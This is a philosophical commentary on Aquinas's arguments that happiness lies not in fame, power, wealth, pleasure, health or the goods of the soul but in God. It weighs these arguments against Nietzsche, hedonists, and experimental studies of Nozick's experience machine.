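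Aquinas argues, in a reply to an objection, that if what people believe about a famous person is true, it reflects a good she already has, and if it is false, she lacks that good. Suppose two novelists have the same reviews, prizes and crowds at readings, but one of them stole her books from a dead friend. If happiness lay in fame, the two would be equally happy, whatever else was true of them. Anyone who thinks the honest novelist has the better life must think that something besides fame makes it better.

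The dilemma is convincing in the thief's case, but it does not quite show that fame adds nothing to the life of the honest novelist, who may reasonably be glad that readers know what she did.

Aquinas answers the argument from eternity that fame is easily lost through false rumors and lasts only by accident, while happiness is stable in its own right. The objector's quotation comes from a passage where Boethius argues the opposite, that even a long-lasting name is nothing compared with eternity. A rumor can ruin a woman's reputation in a week without making her any less honest, which suggests that her reputation was separate from her goodness. Posthumous fame is safer from its owner's misconduct, but the owner is no longer alive to have it.

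### Power

Shea and Dahm define power as the ability to do things, to carry out one's will and to control other people. Article 4 gives three objections in favor of power. The first is that all things seek to be like God, and powerful people resemble God most, which is why Exodus calls rulers "gods". The second is that being able to rule other people as well as oneself is the most complete condition for a human being. The third is that people avoid servitude above all else, so its opposite, power, must be most worth having.

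The nineteenth-century German philosopher Nietzsche offers a much bolder defense in *The Antichrist*, his attack on Christianity. He defines happiness as "the feeling that power increases", which a person has when overcoming resistance. He distinguishes this feeling from contentment, and he prefers war to peace at any price. He calls good whatever heightens power or the feeling of it, and evil whatever comes from weakness. He presents all this as definitions, without arguing for them in that passage.

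Aquinas gives two reasons why happiness cannot lie in power. The first, which draws on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, is that power is a principle, or source of action, whereas happiness is an end. A surgeon's skill exists for the sake of operating, and operating is for the sake of the patient's health. People do sometimes value abilities they never use, such as the freedom to leave their country, but that freedom would be worth little if there were nothing abroad that anyone could want.

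His other reason is that people can use power for good or for evil, while happiness is wholly good. He says that if any kind of happiness could be found here, it would be in the good use of power, which requires virtue. He answers the first two objections in the same way. God cannot misuse power, because God's power and goodness are the same thing, so a ruler's resemblance to God is incomplete if it is only in power. And ruling many people is the best use of power when done well and the worst when done badly.

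Aquinas says that people hate servitude because it prevents them from using their power well. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since slaves also suffer violence and contempt. A simpler reply is that most people are neither slaves nor masters, so hating to take orders gives someone a reason to want freedom but not, by itself, a reason to want to give orders.

Aquinas also quotes Boethius, who says that power cannot drive away worry. Boethius asks whether a man is really powerful if he fears the attendants he frightens. This describes many tyrants well, but if such a man is not really powerful, his misery does not show that real power fails to bring happiness. Boethius's point is a stronger objection to high office than to power in general.

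These arguments do not refute Nietzsche. He identifies happiness with the feeling of growing stronger against resistance, not with having an unused ability. A person could want that feeling for its own sake, so the claim that power is only a source of action does not apply to him. He would also reject the claim that power can be used for evil, since he has redefined evil as what comes from weakness. If Aquinas just repeats that cruelty is evil, he assumes the morality that Nietzsche is attacking.

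Aquinas could ask instead whether the feeling of growing power has to be accurate. Suppose a general's officers send him reports of victories while his army is losing the war, so he feels his power growing every day. If this makes him happy, then the feeling is what matters, and Nietzsche's view is close to the view that happiness is pleasure, despite his contempt for contentment. If it doesn't, then the general needs real power, and Aquinas can fairly ask what that power is for.

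Nietzsche could reply that power is for overcoming further resistance. Mountaineers, for example, choose difficult routes when there are easy ones to the same summit. But a person whose happiness depended on overcoming resistance would have to keep finding more of it, and would never have a complete good. Aquinas would conclude that this was not happiness, while Nietzsche would conclude that Aquinas is wrong about what happiness is. Thomas Hobbes, who denied that desire ever comes to rest, would also think Aquinas wrong. Article 4 cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the idea of a last end. Other readers can still take from Nietzsche the plausible claim that overcoming difficulties is one of the good things in life, although it does not require power over other people.

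### Four arguments against all the goods of fortune

In each of the four general arguments in article 4, Aquinas uses a premise about happiness and a premise about the goods of fortune to conclude that happiness does not lie in any of these goods.

| Argument | Premise about happiness | Premise about the goods of fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Bad owners | Happiness is the highest good, so it is incompatible with any evil. | Bad people have these goods as well as good people. |
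| Missing goods | Happiness is sufficient, so a happy person lacks no good that a human being needs. | A person can have these goods and still lack wisdom, health and other needed goods. |
| Harm | Happiness is a complete good, so no evil can come to anyone from it. | These goods sometimes harm the people who have them. |
| Outside causes | Principles within human beings direct them to happiness by nature. | These goods come mostly from outside causes, and very often from luck. |

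Suppose a woman inherited her father's shipping company and now governs a province, where her portrait hangs in every school. She is rich, admired and powerful, but she is also a poor judge of people and has a painful disease.

A governor who has bribed a judge to ruin an honest competitor still has her money, reputation and office. If happiness lay in these, she would be both corrupt and happy. Aquinas thinks that is impossible, because a corrupt person's good is not complete. But even if he is right, her case shows only that these goods are not the whole of happiness. They could still be part of it, just as health can be part of a good life even though bad people can be healthy.

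The argument from missing goods applies to her directly, even though she has all four goods together and Aquinas considers them one at a time. She can pay for doctors and advisers, but her disease may have no cure, and good advice will not help her if she cannot tell it from bad. As before, the argument shows only that these goods are not the whole of happiness. They could still be part of it, just as the rest of a meal is still food when the vegetables are missing.

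Suppose a rich, famous and powerful woman is ill. Her doctors are too afraid of her to say that her treatment is making her worse, and an admirer recommends an expensive quack, whom she can easily afford. Her power, fame and money have all harmed her. Aquinas's premise is that such goods can harm the people who have them. He cites a line from Ecclesiastes about riches that hurt their owner, and says that the same is obvious of honor, fame and power.

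One might object that her foolishness did the damage, since a wise governor would have found an honest doctor. This is true, but it does not help anyone who thinks the goods of fortune are the whole of happiness, because it means they are safe only for someone who also has wisdom. It does help someone who thinks they are a part of happiness, since something harmful by itself can be harmless in combination with other goods. In any case, a part of happiness does not have to be harmless. Courage gets soldiers killed, and Aquinas counts virtuous activity as part of the happiness of this life.

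Only the argument from outside causes might show that wealth, fame and power are not even parts of happiness. A governor might get her company from her father, her fame from the newspapers and her office from whoever appointed her. She could lose all three in a month without changing herself. If everything in happiness had to come from within a person, these goods would be excluded.

Aquinas's premise is that something within people directs them towards happiness. This does not imply that happiness cannot have an outside cause, because people can be naturally inclined towards something external, as hunger inclines them towards bread. That stronger claim would also conflict with his view that perfect happiness is beyond human powers and requires God's help, because God is an outside cause, although not a matter of luck.

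On Shea and Dahm's more careful reading, happiness must be connected to a person's own intellect and will. People who see God are using their intellects, even if they need help to do so, whereas the governor could become richer or more famous in her sleep. On this reading, the argument shows that the goods of fortune are no part of happiness if happiness is an activity, but someone who thinks of happiness as a collection of goods could still include them.

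### Whole and part

Most of these arguments leave open whether the good in question is part of happiness. They all rely on the principle that if happiness has some feature and a good lacks it, the good is not happiness. The principle is sound, but a part can lack features that the whole has, just as no single plank of a bridge reaches across the river.

Aquinas's separate arguments about each good can show more, because they concern where its value comes from. If an ability is worth having only for its use, then power, like money, is no part of happiness. This fits Aquinas's remark about the good use of power, since governing justly could be part of a person's happiness in this life, with the office as an instrument for doing it. Shea and Dahm say that wealth, power and fame can make people imperfectly happy, but this is true only in the sense that these goods can help people become happy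 without being part of their happiness.

Honor and fame are harder to exclude. If they are only signs, their value belongs to what they signify, and they are not even parts of happiness. Aquinas seems to treat them this way in article 2, where he says that honor attests to happiness and its parts but does not count honor among those parts. Yet he concludes only that happiness does not lie "principally" in honor, and deserved recognition from people one respects seems to be worth something in itself.

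Suppose the governor recovers, learns better judgment and builds a badly needed hospital in the province, but everyone credits her predecessor. On Aquinas's account, the good she did is still hers, and the mistake takes away only a sign of it. A reader could think she has also lost a small part of her happiness and still accept nearly everything in articles 2 to 4.

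## Pleasure

Aquinas needs a new argument to show that pleasure is not happiness, and he gives it in article 6. Unlike the goods of fortune, pleasure is something people cannot have without noticing it. They also don't enjoy things such as concerts only as a means to something else.

Aquinas argues against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person. Shea and Dahm consider hedonism a more serious position now than it was in his time, and they admit that he might seem to dismiss it too quickly.

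### The case for hedonism

Hedonists have disagreed about what kind of life their view recommends. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought the most pleasant life was one free from bodily pain and anxiety, which takes little money. The English reformer Jeremy Bentham held that pleasures differ in value only by amount, which depends on factors such as intensity and duration. Mill thought some kinds of pleasure are also better than others, so a life of reading could be better than a life of eating. Henry Sidgwick, a later Victorian philosopher, described pleasure as a feeling that the person having it finds desirable in itself.

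The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, defines it in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* as the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for any being, and that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant.

The best argument for hedonism starts from how people explain what they do. A man runs to stay healthy, wants to be healthy so that he can hike, and hikes because he enjoys it. It would be odd to ask why he wants to enjoy himself. Aquinas knew this argument, and the first objection he considers in article 6 quotes Aristotle's remark that it is ridiculous to ask someone why he wants to be delighted. If the last end is whatever people want for the sake of nothing further, pleasure seems to fit better than anything else on the list.

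Another argument for identifying happiness with pleasure is that everything desires pleasure, including foolish people and animals, whereas many people do not care about fame. Aquinas also considers the argument that pleasure can take over people's will and reason until they despise every other good.

Hedonists can add their own thought experiment, in which a historian understands her subject better than anyone alive and has loyal friends, but has felt only boredom for forty years. Her life does not seem to be going well for her. Her knowledge and friendships seem to do her little good unless she enjoys them, as a hedonist would expect.

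### Delight as a proper accident

Aquinas's main answer uses a distinction from Aristotle's logic. The essence of a thing is what makes it the kind of thing it is, and a proper accident follows from the essence without being part of it. For example, human beings are by definition rational, mortal animals. Because they are rational, they can see the point of a joke, so all of them are able to laugh, but this ability is not what makes them human.

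He applies the distinction to happiness as follows.

1. People feel delight because they have some good that suits them, whether in reality, in hope or at least in memory.
2. If that good is complete, it is happiness itself.
3. If it is incomplete, it is a share in happiness, which may be close, remote or only apparent.
4. Delight therefore follows from happiness or from some part of it, real or apparent.
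5. What follows from a thing in this way is not its essence.
6. So even the delight that comes with perfect happiness is not what happiness is.

Suppose a woman's son recovers from a dangerous illness. She was glad last week when the doctors gave her hope, she is glad today that he is well, and she will be glad in ten years when she remembers it. All three times, she is glad about his recovery, which is the good she wanted.

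This argument applies to the best possible delight as much as to the pleasure of a warm bath, and it does not treat pleasure as low or sinful.

The comparison with laughter is inexact because, in Aquinas's view, only human beings can laugh, but people who are far from happy also feel delight, sometimes in things that harm them. He allows for this by saying that delight can follow from an apparent good. For example, a man may enjoy a flattering lie because he thinks he has a quality that he lacks.

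A hedonist could accept that delight comes after a good and still deny that the good matters more than the delight. Health, for example, comes after medicine but is the reason for taking it. The argument therefore depends on step 1, and on whether a good can suit a person independently of the pleasure it gives.

Shea and Dahm offer some evidence that it can. They say something goes wrong when people pursue pleasure apart from the good it normally follows, as with fast food without nutrition, sex without love, or success without honest effort. A hedonist can easily explain what is wrong with the fast food, because bad health leads to less pleasure later. Dishonest success is harder for her to explain, since a cheat who is never caught may enjoy his prize for the rest of his life.

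### Bodily pleasure

Aquinas distinguishes delight in general from bodily pleasure. Following Aristotle, he says that bodily delights came to be called "pleasures" because more people know them, although other delights are more powerful. He then argues that bodily pleasure is not even a proper accident of happiness, meaning something that follows from happiness without being part of its essence.

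Bodily pleasure follows from a good that a person perceives with the senses. The senses work through bodily organs and perceive only particular things, such as this peach. Aquinas thinks the intellect has no bodily organ, so it can grasp universals, such as what a peach is. Because a universal covers infinitely many particular things, the intellect is unlimited in a way the senses are not. He concludes that a good that suits the body is very small compared with the good of the soul, and cannot be a person's complete good. The pleasure it gives is therefore not the delight that follows from the complete good.

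This is a weak argument, because the range of what a power can grasp is little evidence of how much good it does anyone. The concept of a pebble covers infinitely many pebbles, but a hungry person is better off with one peach. Aquinas has a simpler argument available that needs no theory of the intellect. A complete good would leave nothing to desire, but a mother who has just eaten an excellent peach still wants to know how her son is. Neither argument counts much against Epicurus or Mill, who did not think the best pleasures were bodily.

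Aquinas also quotes Boethius, who says that pleasures end in sadness and that if they could make people happy, animals would be happy too. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, calls the second charge the "philosophy of swine" objection and names it as one of the two main reasons for hedonism's decline. Hedonists can reply that a contented pig is doing well for a pig. They need not say that its life is as good as a contented person's, although Bentham would have to compare the amounts of pleasure in the two lives before deciding whether it is.

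Aquinas also does not take the strength of people's desire for bodily pleasure as evidence of how good that pleasure is. He attributes the desire's strength to how noticeable bodily pleasures are. Human knowledge begins with the senses, he explains, so people notice what the senses do more than what the intellect does.

### Why people want to be pleased

In his reply to the first objection, Aquinas agrees that people want delight for its own sake if "for the sake of" refers to a final cause, or purpose, because delight has no further purpose. But the phrase can also refer to a formal cause, which makes something what it is, or to an efficient cause, which brings it about. In *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, he says that in these senses people want delight for the sake of the good they delight in, because that good produces the delight and gives it its form.

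Aquinas describes delight as desire coming to rest in a good. A heavy object's weight both carries it to the ground and keeps it there, he says. In the same way, people want a good and want to delight in it for the same reason.

Ordinary conversation supports Aquinas. It is silly to ask a man who says he is pleased what he hopes to gain by being pleased, but it is normal to ask what he is pleased about. He might answer that his daughter has passed an exam, which he takes to be a good thing. The hedonist notices that the first question is silly but overlooks the second.

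Aquinas deals with the universal desire for pleasure in the same way. Everyone wants delight, just as everyone wants what is good, but they want delight because of the good, not the other way around.

So the hedonist's best evidence fits Aquinas's theory as well as it fits hers. This does not show that she is wrong. She can reverse the explanation and say that the exam result is good for the father because it pleases him. Crisp's second claim, that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, commits her to something like this. Aquinas denies it, but in article 6 he only assumes that things are good before they please anyone.

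The dispute depends partly on what pleasure is. Crisp contrasts the theory that enjoyment is a special "feeling tone" with the theory that it is any experience towards which a person takes a certain attitude, such as desire. He defends the first. If he is right, a good joke and a hot bath produce the same kind of feeling, and it hardly matters which one a person uses to get it. If enjoyment depends on an attitude, the attitude must have an object, and it becomes plausible that the object gives each delight its form. But even this would not prove Aquinas's point, since the joke might be good for people only because they take that attitude towards it.

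The hedonist's explanation fits some pleasures better. A woman who drinks artificially sweetened lemonade gets the pleasure of sugar without any nourishment. Aquinas might call the sweetness an apparent good, but she knows the drink has no sugar, and she isn't disappointed, because she wanted something that tasted sweet. Here it seems right to say that the drink is good because she likes it.

The example of the sick boy's mother fits Aquinas's explanation better. She would refuse a pill that made her just as glad while her son stayed ill. But her refusal is not decisive, because she loves him and may be putting his good ahead of her own. A clearer test would have someone choose between pleasure and other goods when nobody else's interests are at stake.

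### Whether happiness needs delight

In question 4, Aquinas asks whether happiness requires delight, and then whether delight matters more than vision, meaning the activity of seeing God, which he identifies with perfect happiness. He says that happiness requires delight in the way that fire requires heat. Delight accompanies happiness rather than preparing people for it or helping them reach it. When people attain the complete good, their desire comes to rest, and this rest is delight, so nobody could be perfectly happy without it.

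Aquinas can therefore agree that the bored historian is not happy. Her boredom shows that she lacks the complete good, but not that enjoyment was the only good she could have had. He has a harder time explaining why the goods she does have seem to benefit her so little.

The comparison with fire can also support the hedonist, since people often light fires to keep warm, so Aquinas needs a further argument that vision matters more than delight. He argues that the will comes to rest in an activity because the activity is good. The goodness of the activity therefore comes first, and those who see God do not do so in order to feel at rest.

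One objection is that nature seems to have attached pleasure to eating and mating so that animals will do them. Aquinas grants that animals do these things for pleasure, because their senses perceive only particular pleasant things, but he says humans can understand what is good in general and aim at it. He adds that God attached the pleasures for the sake of the activities. That may be true of pleasure's origin, but an animal that eats for pleasure may still benefit more from the pleasure than from anything else in the meal.

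Aquinas is more persuasive about how delight affects what people do. They do things with more care and persistence when they enjoy them, whereas unrelated pleasures distract them. A pianist will practise a piece better if she loves it, and worse if she can hear a good party next door. People who think of pleasure as a separate reward can easily miss that it improves the activity.

### The experience machine

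The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. Scientists could stimulate their brains to make them think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they were floating in a tank. Nozick asks whether they should plug in for life, and expects them to refuse.

In a 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick adds that friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines. Everyone can have one, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. People who plug in forget that they have done so.

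The experience machine gives people pleasure without the goods they usually take pleasure in. In Aquinas's terms, a man inside it delights in apparent goods, since the novel and the friend he enjoys don't exist. According to Shea and Dahm, he lacks contact with reality, actions of his own, virtue, and relationships with other people.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the simplest argument from the experience machine. If hedonism were true, nearly all reasonable people would plug in, but they wouldn't, so hedonism is false. However, even reasonable people sometimes refuse what would be best for them, so the encyclopedia favors a more cautious argument. Most people seem to care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good in itself. This argument depends on how many people refuse to plug in and why.

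### What people choose

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked undergraduates who had not studied philosophy to imagine that, by mistake, they had spent their whole lives so far in a machine, and to say whether they wanted to be unplugged. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some versions also described their real lives. About 24 students answered each version.

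In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave first-year philosophy and marketing students either Nozick's scenario or a new one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers told the students to assume that the machine works perfectly, ignore the effects on anyone else, and say which choice would be best for Boris.

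In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. He recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Weijers later used the same website for two more scenarios, described in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). In both, participants decide for themselves whether to move permanently into a machine where life is much more enjoyable and free of illness. In the second scenario, all their family and friends have already moved into separate machines.

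| Researcher | Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | leave the machine for an unknown real life | about 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | leave it for a maximum security prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | leave it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | about 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Nozick's original scenario | 79 | 84% |
| Weijers | Boris, with much more pleasure in the machine | 77 | 45% |
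| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers | a permanent place in a machine | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers | the same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 32% |

The answers vary so much with the details that Nozick's original scenario cannot refute hedonism by itself.

### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If people simply valued reality more than pleasure, their choice should not depend on whether they start inside the machine or outside it. Yet most people who imagine starting in reality want to stay there, while only about half of those who imagine starting in the machine want to leave. De Brigard also told one group that their real lives would be nothing like the lives they knew, and 59% of that group chose to stay in the machine, compared with 46% of those who heard no details.

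His groups were too small to support precise conclusions, since the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The encyclopedia reports only the 13% figure from his study and doesn't mention the prison, which makes the effect of reversing the choice look much larger than it was.

A survey that Weijers ran in 2011 gives a better estimate of status quo bias. In one version, Boris was offered a place in a machine, and 48% of 93 students thought he should accept. In the other, he had already spent half his life in one, so neither option was the status quo, and 60% of 124 students thought he should choose the machine. The 12-point difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In slides from 2018, Weijers put the total difference between Nozick's scenario and the most neutral one at 40 points, and attributed 12 of these to the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger,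 and 16 to removing other distractions. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the bias could account for 12 to 24 points.

Some of this may not be bias. Basil Smith, a critic of De Brigard, pointed out in 2011 that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, and that it is not irrational to mind this. Weijers's later scenarios support him, since the proportion of participants willing to plug in rose from 42% to 68% when they learned that their families and friends had gone into machines of their own. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that people matter to us more than reality does.

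This conclusion does not help hedonists much. In both scenarios the machine offered convincing and even improved copies of the participants' favorite people. Participants who would refuse the copies while their real friends were available, but accept them once those friends had gone, seem to care about having real friends. A hedonist could suspect that these participants were thinking of their duties to their friends, although Weijers had told them not to.

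People also tend to ignore the rules of the thought experiment. In Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that broke the rules, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Excluding these people would still leave about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances. Philosophers do not seem to follow the rules any better. The encyclopedia describes a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which such mistakes affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

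Another study from 2018, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, replaced the machine with a pill, and the proportion choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But a person who takes the pill still sees real things and talks to real people, so the proportion may have risen because people dislike tanks and electrodes or because they dislike losing contact with the world.

### What hedonists can reply

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. Weijers's case of Boris looks like good evidence for this view, since a small majority chose the machine for Boris once Weijers had reduced the status quo bias.

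Rowland points out that this majority need not be hedonists. They may think reality is good in itself but pleasure matters more, and so would choose the machine whenever it offered enough extra pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, because far more students wanted to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

When reality and the machine offered equal pleasure, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The encyclopedia objects that he should have let people answer that the two lives were equally good. It also argues that even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should choose reality, which is a "freebie" in this scenario because choosing it sacrifices no pleasure and it might be worth something.

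Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. These explanations answer the worry that they were secretly hedonists, but they may still have been willing to give up very little pleasure for reality. Nozick's scenario is better for finding out how much people value reality, because they have to give up something to keep it.

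Hedonists can also question whether the participants were thinking about what is good for Boris. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that a real life contributes something to the world, so people may rate it higher for moral reasons. People may do this even when told to ignore morality.

A 2021 study by K. Inglis has a similar difficulty. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world where everyone is connected to a machine that produces pure bliss without simulating a world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. But a question about the future of the world invites moral judgments, and some participants may have imagined the bliss as boring.

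Studies that don't involve experience machines suggest much the same view of pleasure as Rowland's. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues asked people how well life had gone for a painter called Richard, varying his happiness, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how successful he was. All three affected people's answers, happiness especially strongly. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* also describes research by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron about a man who is cheerful only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. People's judgments of his life depended mostly on how he felt, but the truth made more difference when they were asked whether he was "doing well" than when they were asked whether he was "happy".

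Even if most people think that pleasure matters a great deal but is not the only good, hedonists can still say that most people are wrong. People who care about the truth usually avoid nasty surprises and so live more pleasantly, and they may go on caring about it from habit, even in an imagined case where it brings them nothing. This explanation is reasonable, but a critic could explain away the value of pleasure just as easily, by saying that people care about pleasure because it usually guides them towards food and away from fire.

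Aquinas would not decide the question by majority opinion, since he thinks people should take their view of human goods from those with good judgment. But the machine also raises a problem for his account. Nearly nine in ten of De Brigard's students would rather stay in it than wake up in prison. They might only want to avoid prison, so a better comparison is with an equally long dreamless sleep. The machine seems clearly better than that, even though the friendships and achievements a man enjoys inside it do not exist. If delight got all its value from the real goods it follows, this man's delight would have no value.

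Aquinas could answer that the man still has some real goods, because he really is thinking and imagining. That may account for his pleasure in solving a chess problem, which he can do in a tank, but it is less convincing for his pleasure in being loved.

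## Health, virtue and every other created good

Three kinds of good are left on Aquinas's list: the goods of the body, the goods of the soul, and created goods in general.

### Health and survival

People who fall seriously ill often stop caring about money and reputation. An objector in article 5 quotes a verse saying that no riches are better than bodily health. Another argues that everything seeks above all to go on existing, so happiness must lie in whatever keeps a person alive. Aquinas's reply therefore deals mostly with survival.

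In his first argument, Aquinas compares a person to a ship. A captain's highest aim is not to preserve his ship, because the ship is for sailing, and a captain with no other aim would keep it in port. People likewise have charge of themselves through their reason and will, and they too exist for the sake of something further, so staying alive cannot be their last end.

The comparison works only if human beings exist for the sake of something else, and Aquinas supports this only by saying that a human being is not the highest good. A weaker version of the argument does not assume that people have such a purpose. People want to stay alive so that they can see their children grow up or finish their work, and few would want to spend fifty more years in a coma. Survival by itself is therefore not what they ultimately want, although health could still be part of happiness.

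Aquinas's second argument is that even if survival were the last end, happiness would not be a bodily good, because human beings have both a soul and a body, and the body serves the soul as a tool serves its user. He adds that the soul does not depend on the body for its existence. Other medieval philosophers doubted that reason could establish this. John Duns Scotus, for example, says in *Philosophical Writings* that there are probable arguments for the soul's immortality but no proof.

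The claim that the body serves the soul does not depend on the soul being immortal. A violinist, for example, trains her fingers to play music she understands. However, a sprinter may train her concentration to run faster, so the mind sometimes serves the body. Aquinas could answer that the whole person chooses to run a race, and that nobody would call running it a good if her legs did it while she slept.

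Aquinas also points out that lions are stronger than people and deer are faster, although people surpass animals in happiness. This counts against identifying happiness with strength or speed, but not with health, since a healthy lion is no healthier than a healthy person.

### Virtue and knowledge

The goods of the soul are much better candidates for happiness. A woman who judges wisely, treats people justly and understands a good deal about the world has goods that nobody can steal and no rumor can destroy. She wants them for their own sake, and she cannot use justice to do wrong the way a tyrant can use power. Aristotle thought happiness was activity of this kind, and an objector in article 7 reaches a similar view by elimination. He says that all human goods are external, bodily or in the soul, and Aquinas has already rejected the first two kinds.

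Aquinas agrees in part. Happiness, in the sense of attaining the good people seek, belongs to the soul, but that good lies outside it. He gives two arguments for this, which differ in scope.

The soul begins with abilities that it has not yet used. A child who knows no geometry can learn it, and one who is not yet just can become so. Abilities exist for the sake of what they make possible, so the soul cannot be its own last end. This argument rules out the soul and its powers, but it does not rule out Aristotle's view, which is about the acts those powers are for, such as understanding and judging justly.

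In article 7, Aquinas argues that happiness cannot consist in an act of the soul, because the will's object is the universal good and anything in the soul is only a limited good. This anticipates the main argument of article 8, so article 7 cannot refute Aristotle independently of article 8.

A simpler argument would partly support Aquinas's conclusion. An astronomer trying to understand a galaxy studies the galaxy, not her own understanding. A good judge tries to give people what they deserve, and would be a worse judge if he thought mainly about his own justice. Such activities are directed at things outside the person, and Aquinas allows in a reply that "a good of the soul" can include these objects. But galaxies and defendants are created goods, so this argument does not show that happiness is found in God.

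Another objection is that people love themselves more than anything they want for themselves, just as a man who wants money for a friend loves the friend more than the money. Happiness is what they love most, so it should be something in them. Aquinas replies that loving a person for whom we want a good and loving the good itself are two kinds of love. A mother may love her son more than the school she wants for him, but the school is still the good she wants. Likewise, people can love themselves as the ones for whom they want happiness without being the good that makes them happy.

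Duns Scotus states the case for a life of virtue and knowledge fairly, though he does not think such a life is the highest happiness. He imagines someone without faith who believes that people can be happy in this life. This person thinks it reasonable to want what suits human nature, which is mortal as far as he can tell, so he can accept that his happiness will end when he dies. Illness, misfortune and gaps in knowledge would spoil the happiness of a purely spiritual being, but he does not think they rule out the happiness that human beings can reach.

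Aquinas would call this imperfect happiness and agree that it is worth having. He disagrees about whether a person who had it would still have something to want.

### The argument of article 8

The main answer in *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In* is only a few sentences long. It runs as follows.

1. Happiness is a complete good, which leaves nothing to desire.
2. The object of the will is the universal good, just as the object of the intellect is universal truth.
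3. So nothing except the universal good can satisfy the will.
4. Every created thing has only participated goodness, so the universal good is found in God alone.
5. So only God can satisfy the will, and happiness lies in God alone.

Aquinas uses "the will" to mean the kind of desire that follows understanding. It lets people want things they could never perceive through the senses, such as fair trials in a distant country or a cure for a disease that nobody in their family has.

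To participate in something is to have a share of it. Iron in a forge gets its heat from the fire and has only as much as the fire has given it. Aquinas thinks creatures are good in a similar way. They receive their goodness from God, and each has only some of it. God is goodness itself, without any limit, and so does not have a share of it.

Aquinas makes a parallel point about existence in article 5. Existence in the fullest sense includes every perfection, but each creature exists only as the kind of thing it is. A stone exists without being alive, and a tree is alive without understanding anything. Goodness is similarly divided among created things, so that bread can nourish us while a wise friend can give us advice. Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio*, his edited Oxford lectures, reports an argument that uses the same idea, with a quotation from Augustine, who tells readers to take away this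 good and that good and to see, if they can, "the good of every good".

"Participated goodness" therefore combines two claims, that the goodness of creatures is limited and that it comes from God. An atheist can accept the first, which by itself shows that no creature is good in every way. Aquinas needs the second to explain why God would be enough for happiness. If everything good about bread and friends comes from God, God must already have it in some higher form, and a person who attained God would not miss it. Many readers will find it hard to imagine what the goodness of bread could be like in something that is not bread.

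One objector proposes the whole created universe as the good that satisfies people. This would answer the complaint that each creature lacks what others have. Aquinas replies that the universe is directed to God as its end, and that its goodness is still finite. The first reply would not persuade anyone who doubts that the universe has an end. The second is better, but it leaves open whether a person needs an infinite good.

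### Two meanings of "universal good"

Premise 2 is most plausible if "the universal good" means goodness in general, because people want things only when something about them seems good. But premise 4 is about one thing that is good in every way. If the phrase means different things in the two premises, the argument is invalid.

Similarly, the object of sight is color in general, because people can see things of any color. It does not follow that they are looking for one thing that has every color, or that they will be dissatisfied until they see it.

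English translations of article 8 reflect the ambiguity. One has "the universal good", while the one in *Thomas Aquinas on Happiness* has "what is universally good". The second phrase suggests a thing that is good in every way, which makes premise 4 easier to accept and premise 2 harder. Aquinas's Latin, *universale bonum*, can have either meaning.

In *Man's Ultimate Purpose And Goal*, the French Dominican Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange distinguishes what is universal "in the order of predication", meaning a term that applies to many things, from what is universal in being and causing. He grants that the will's natural object is universal good in the first sense, which is found to a limited degree in everything good. But he argues that people want real goods, not the mere idea of goodness, and that only God is both a real and a universal good.

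This reply is not convincing. A hungry man wants a real meal, not the idea of one, but he does not want one real thing that is universally a meal. Any of a hundred dinners would do. In the same way, various real goods, each of them limited, could satisfy a desire for real goods.

Aquinas has a better defense, which avoids the ambiguity by relying on premise 1. People can want anything they understand to be good. A limited good always lacks some other good, so someone who has it can still want what it lacks, and their desire is not completely satisfied. In this defense, "universal good" in premise 2 can mean goodness in general, and the demand for complete satisfaction requires something unlimited.

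### Being able to want more

The repaired argument assumes that people who can want more are not yet satisfied. But a reader who could enjoy any novel in the library may be perfectly content with the one in her hands. The moral theologian Germain Grisez observes that people do settle for less than complete fulfillment, which they could not do if the will necessarily aimed at it. Augros quotes this objection in order to answer it in *In Defense of God's Power to Satisfy the Human Heart*.

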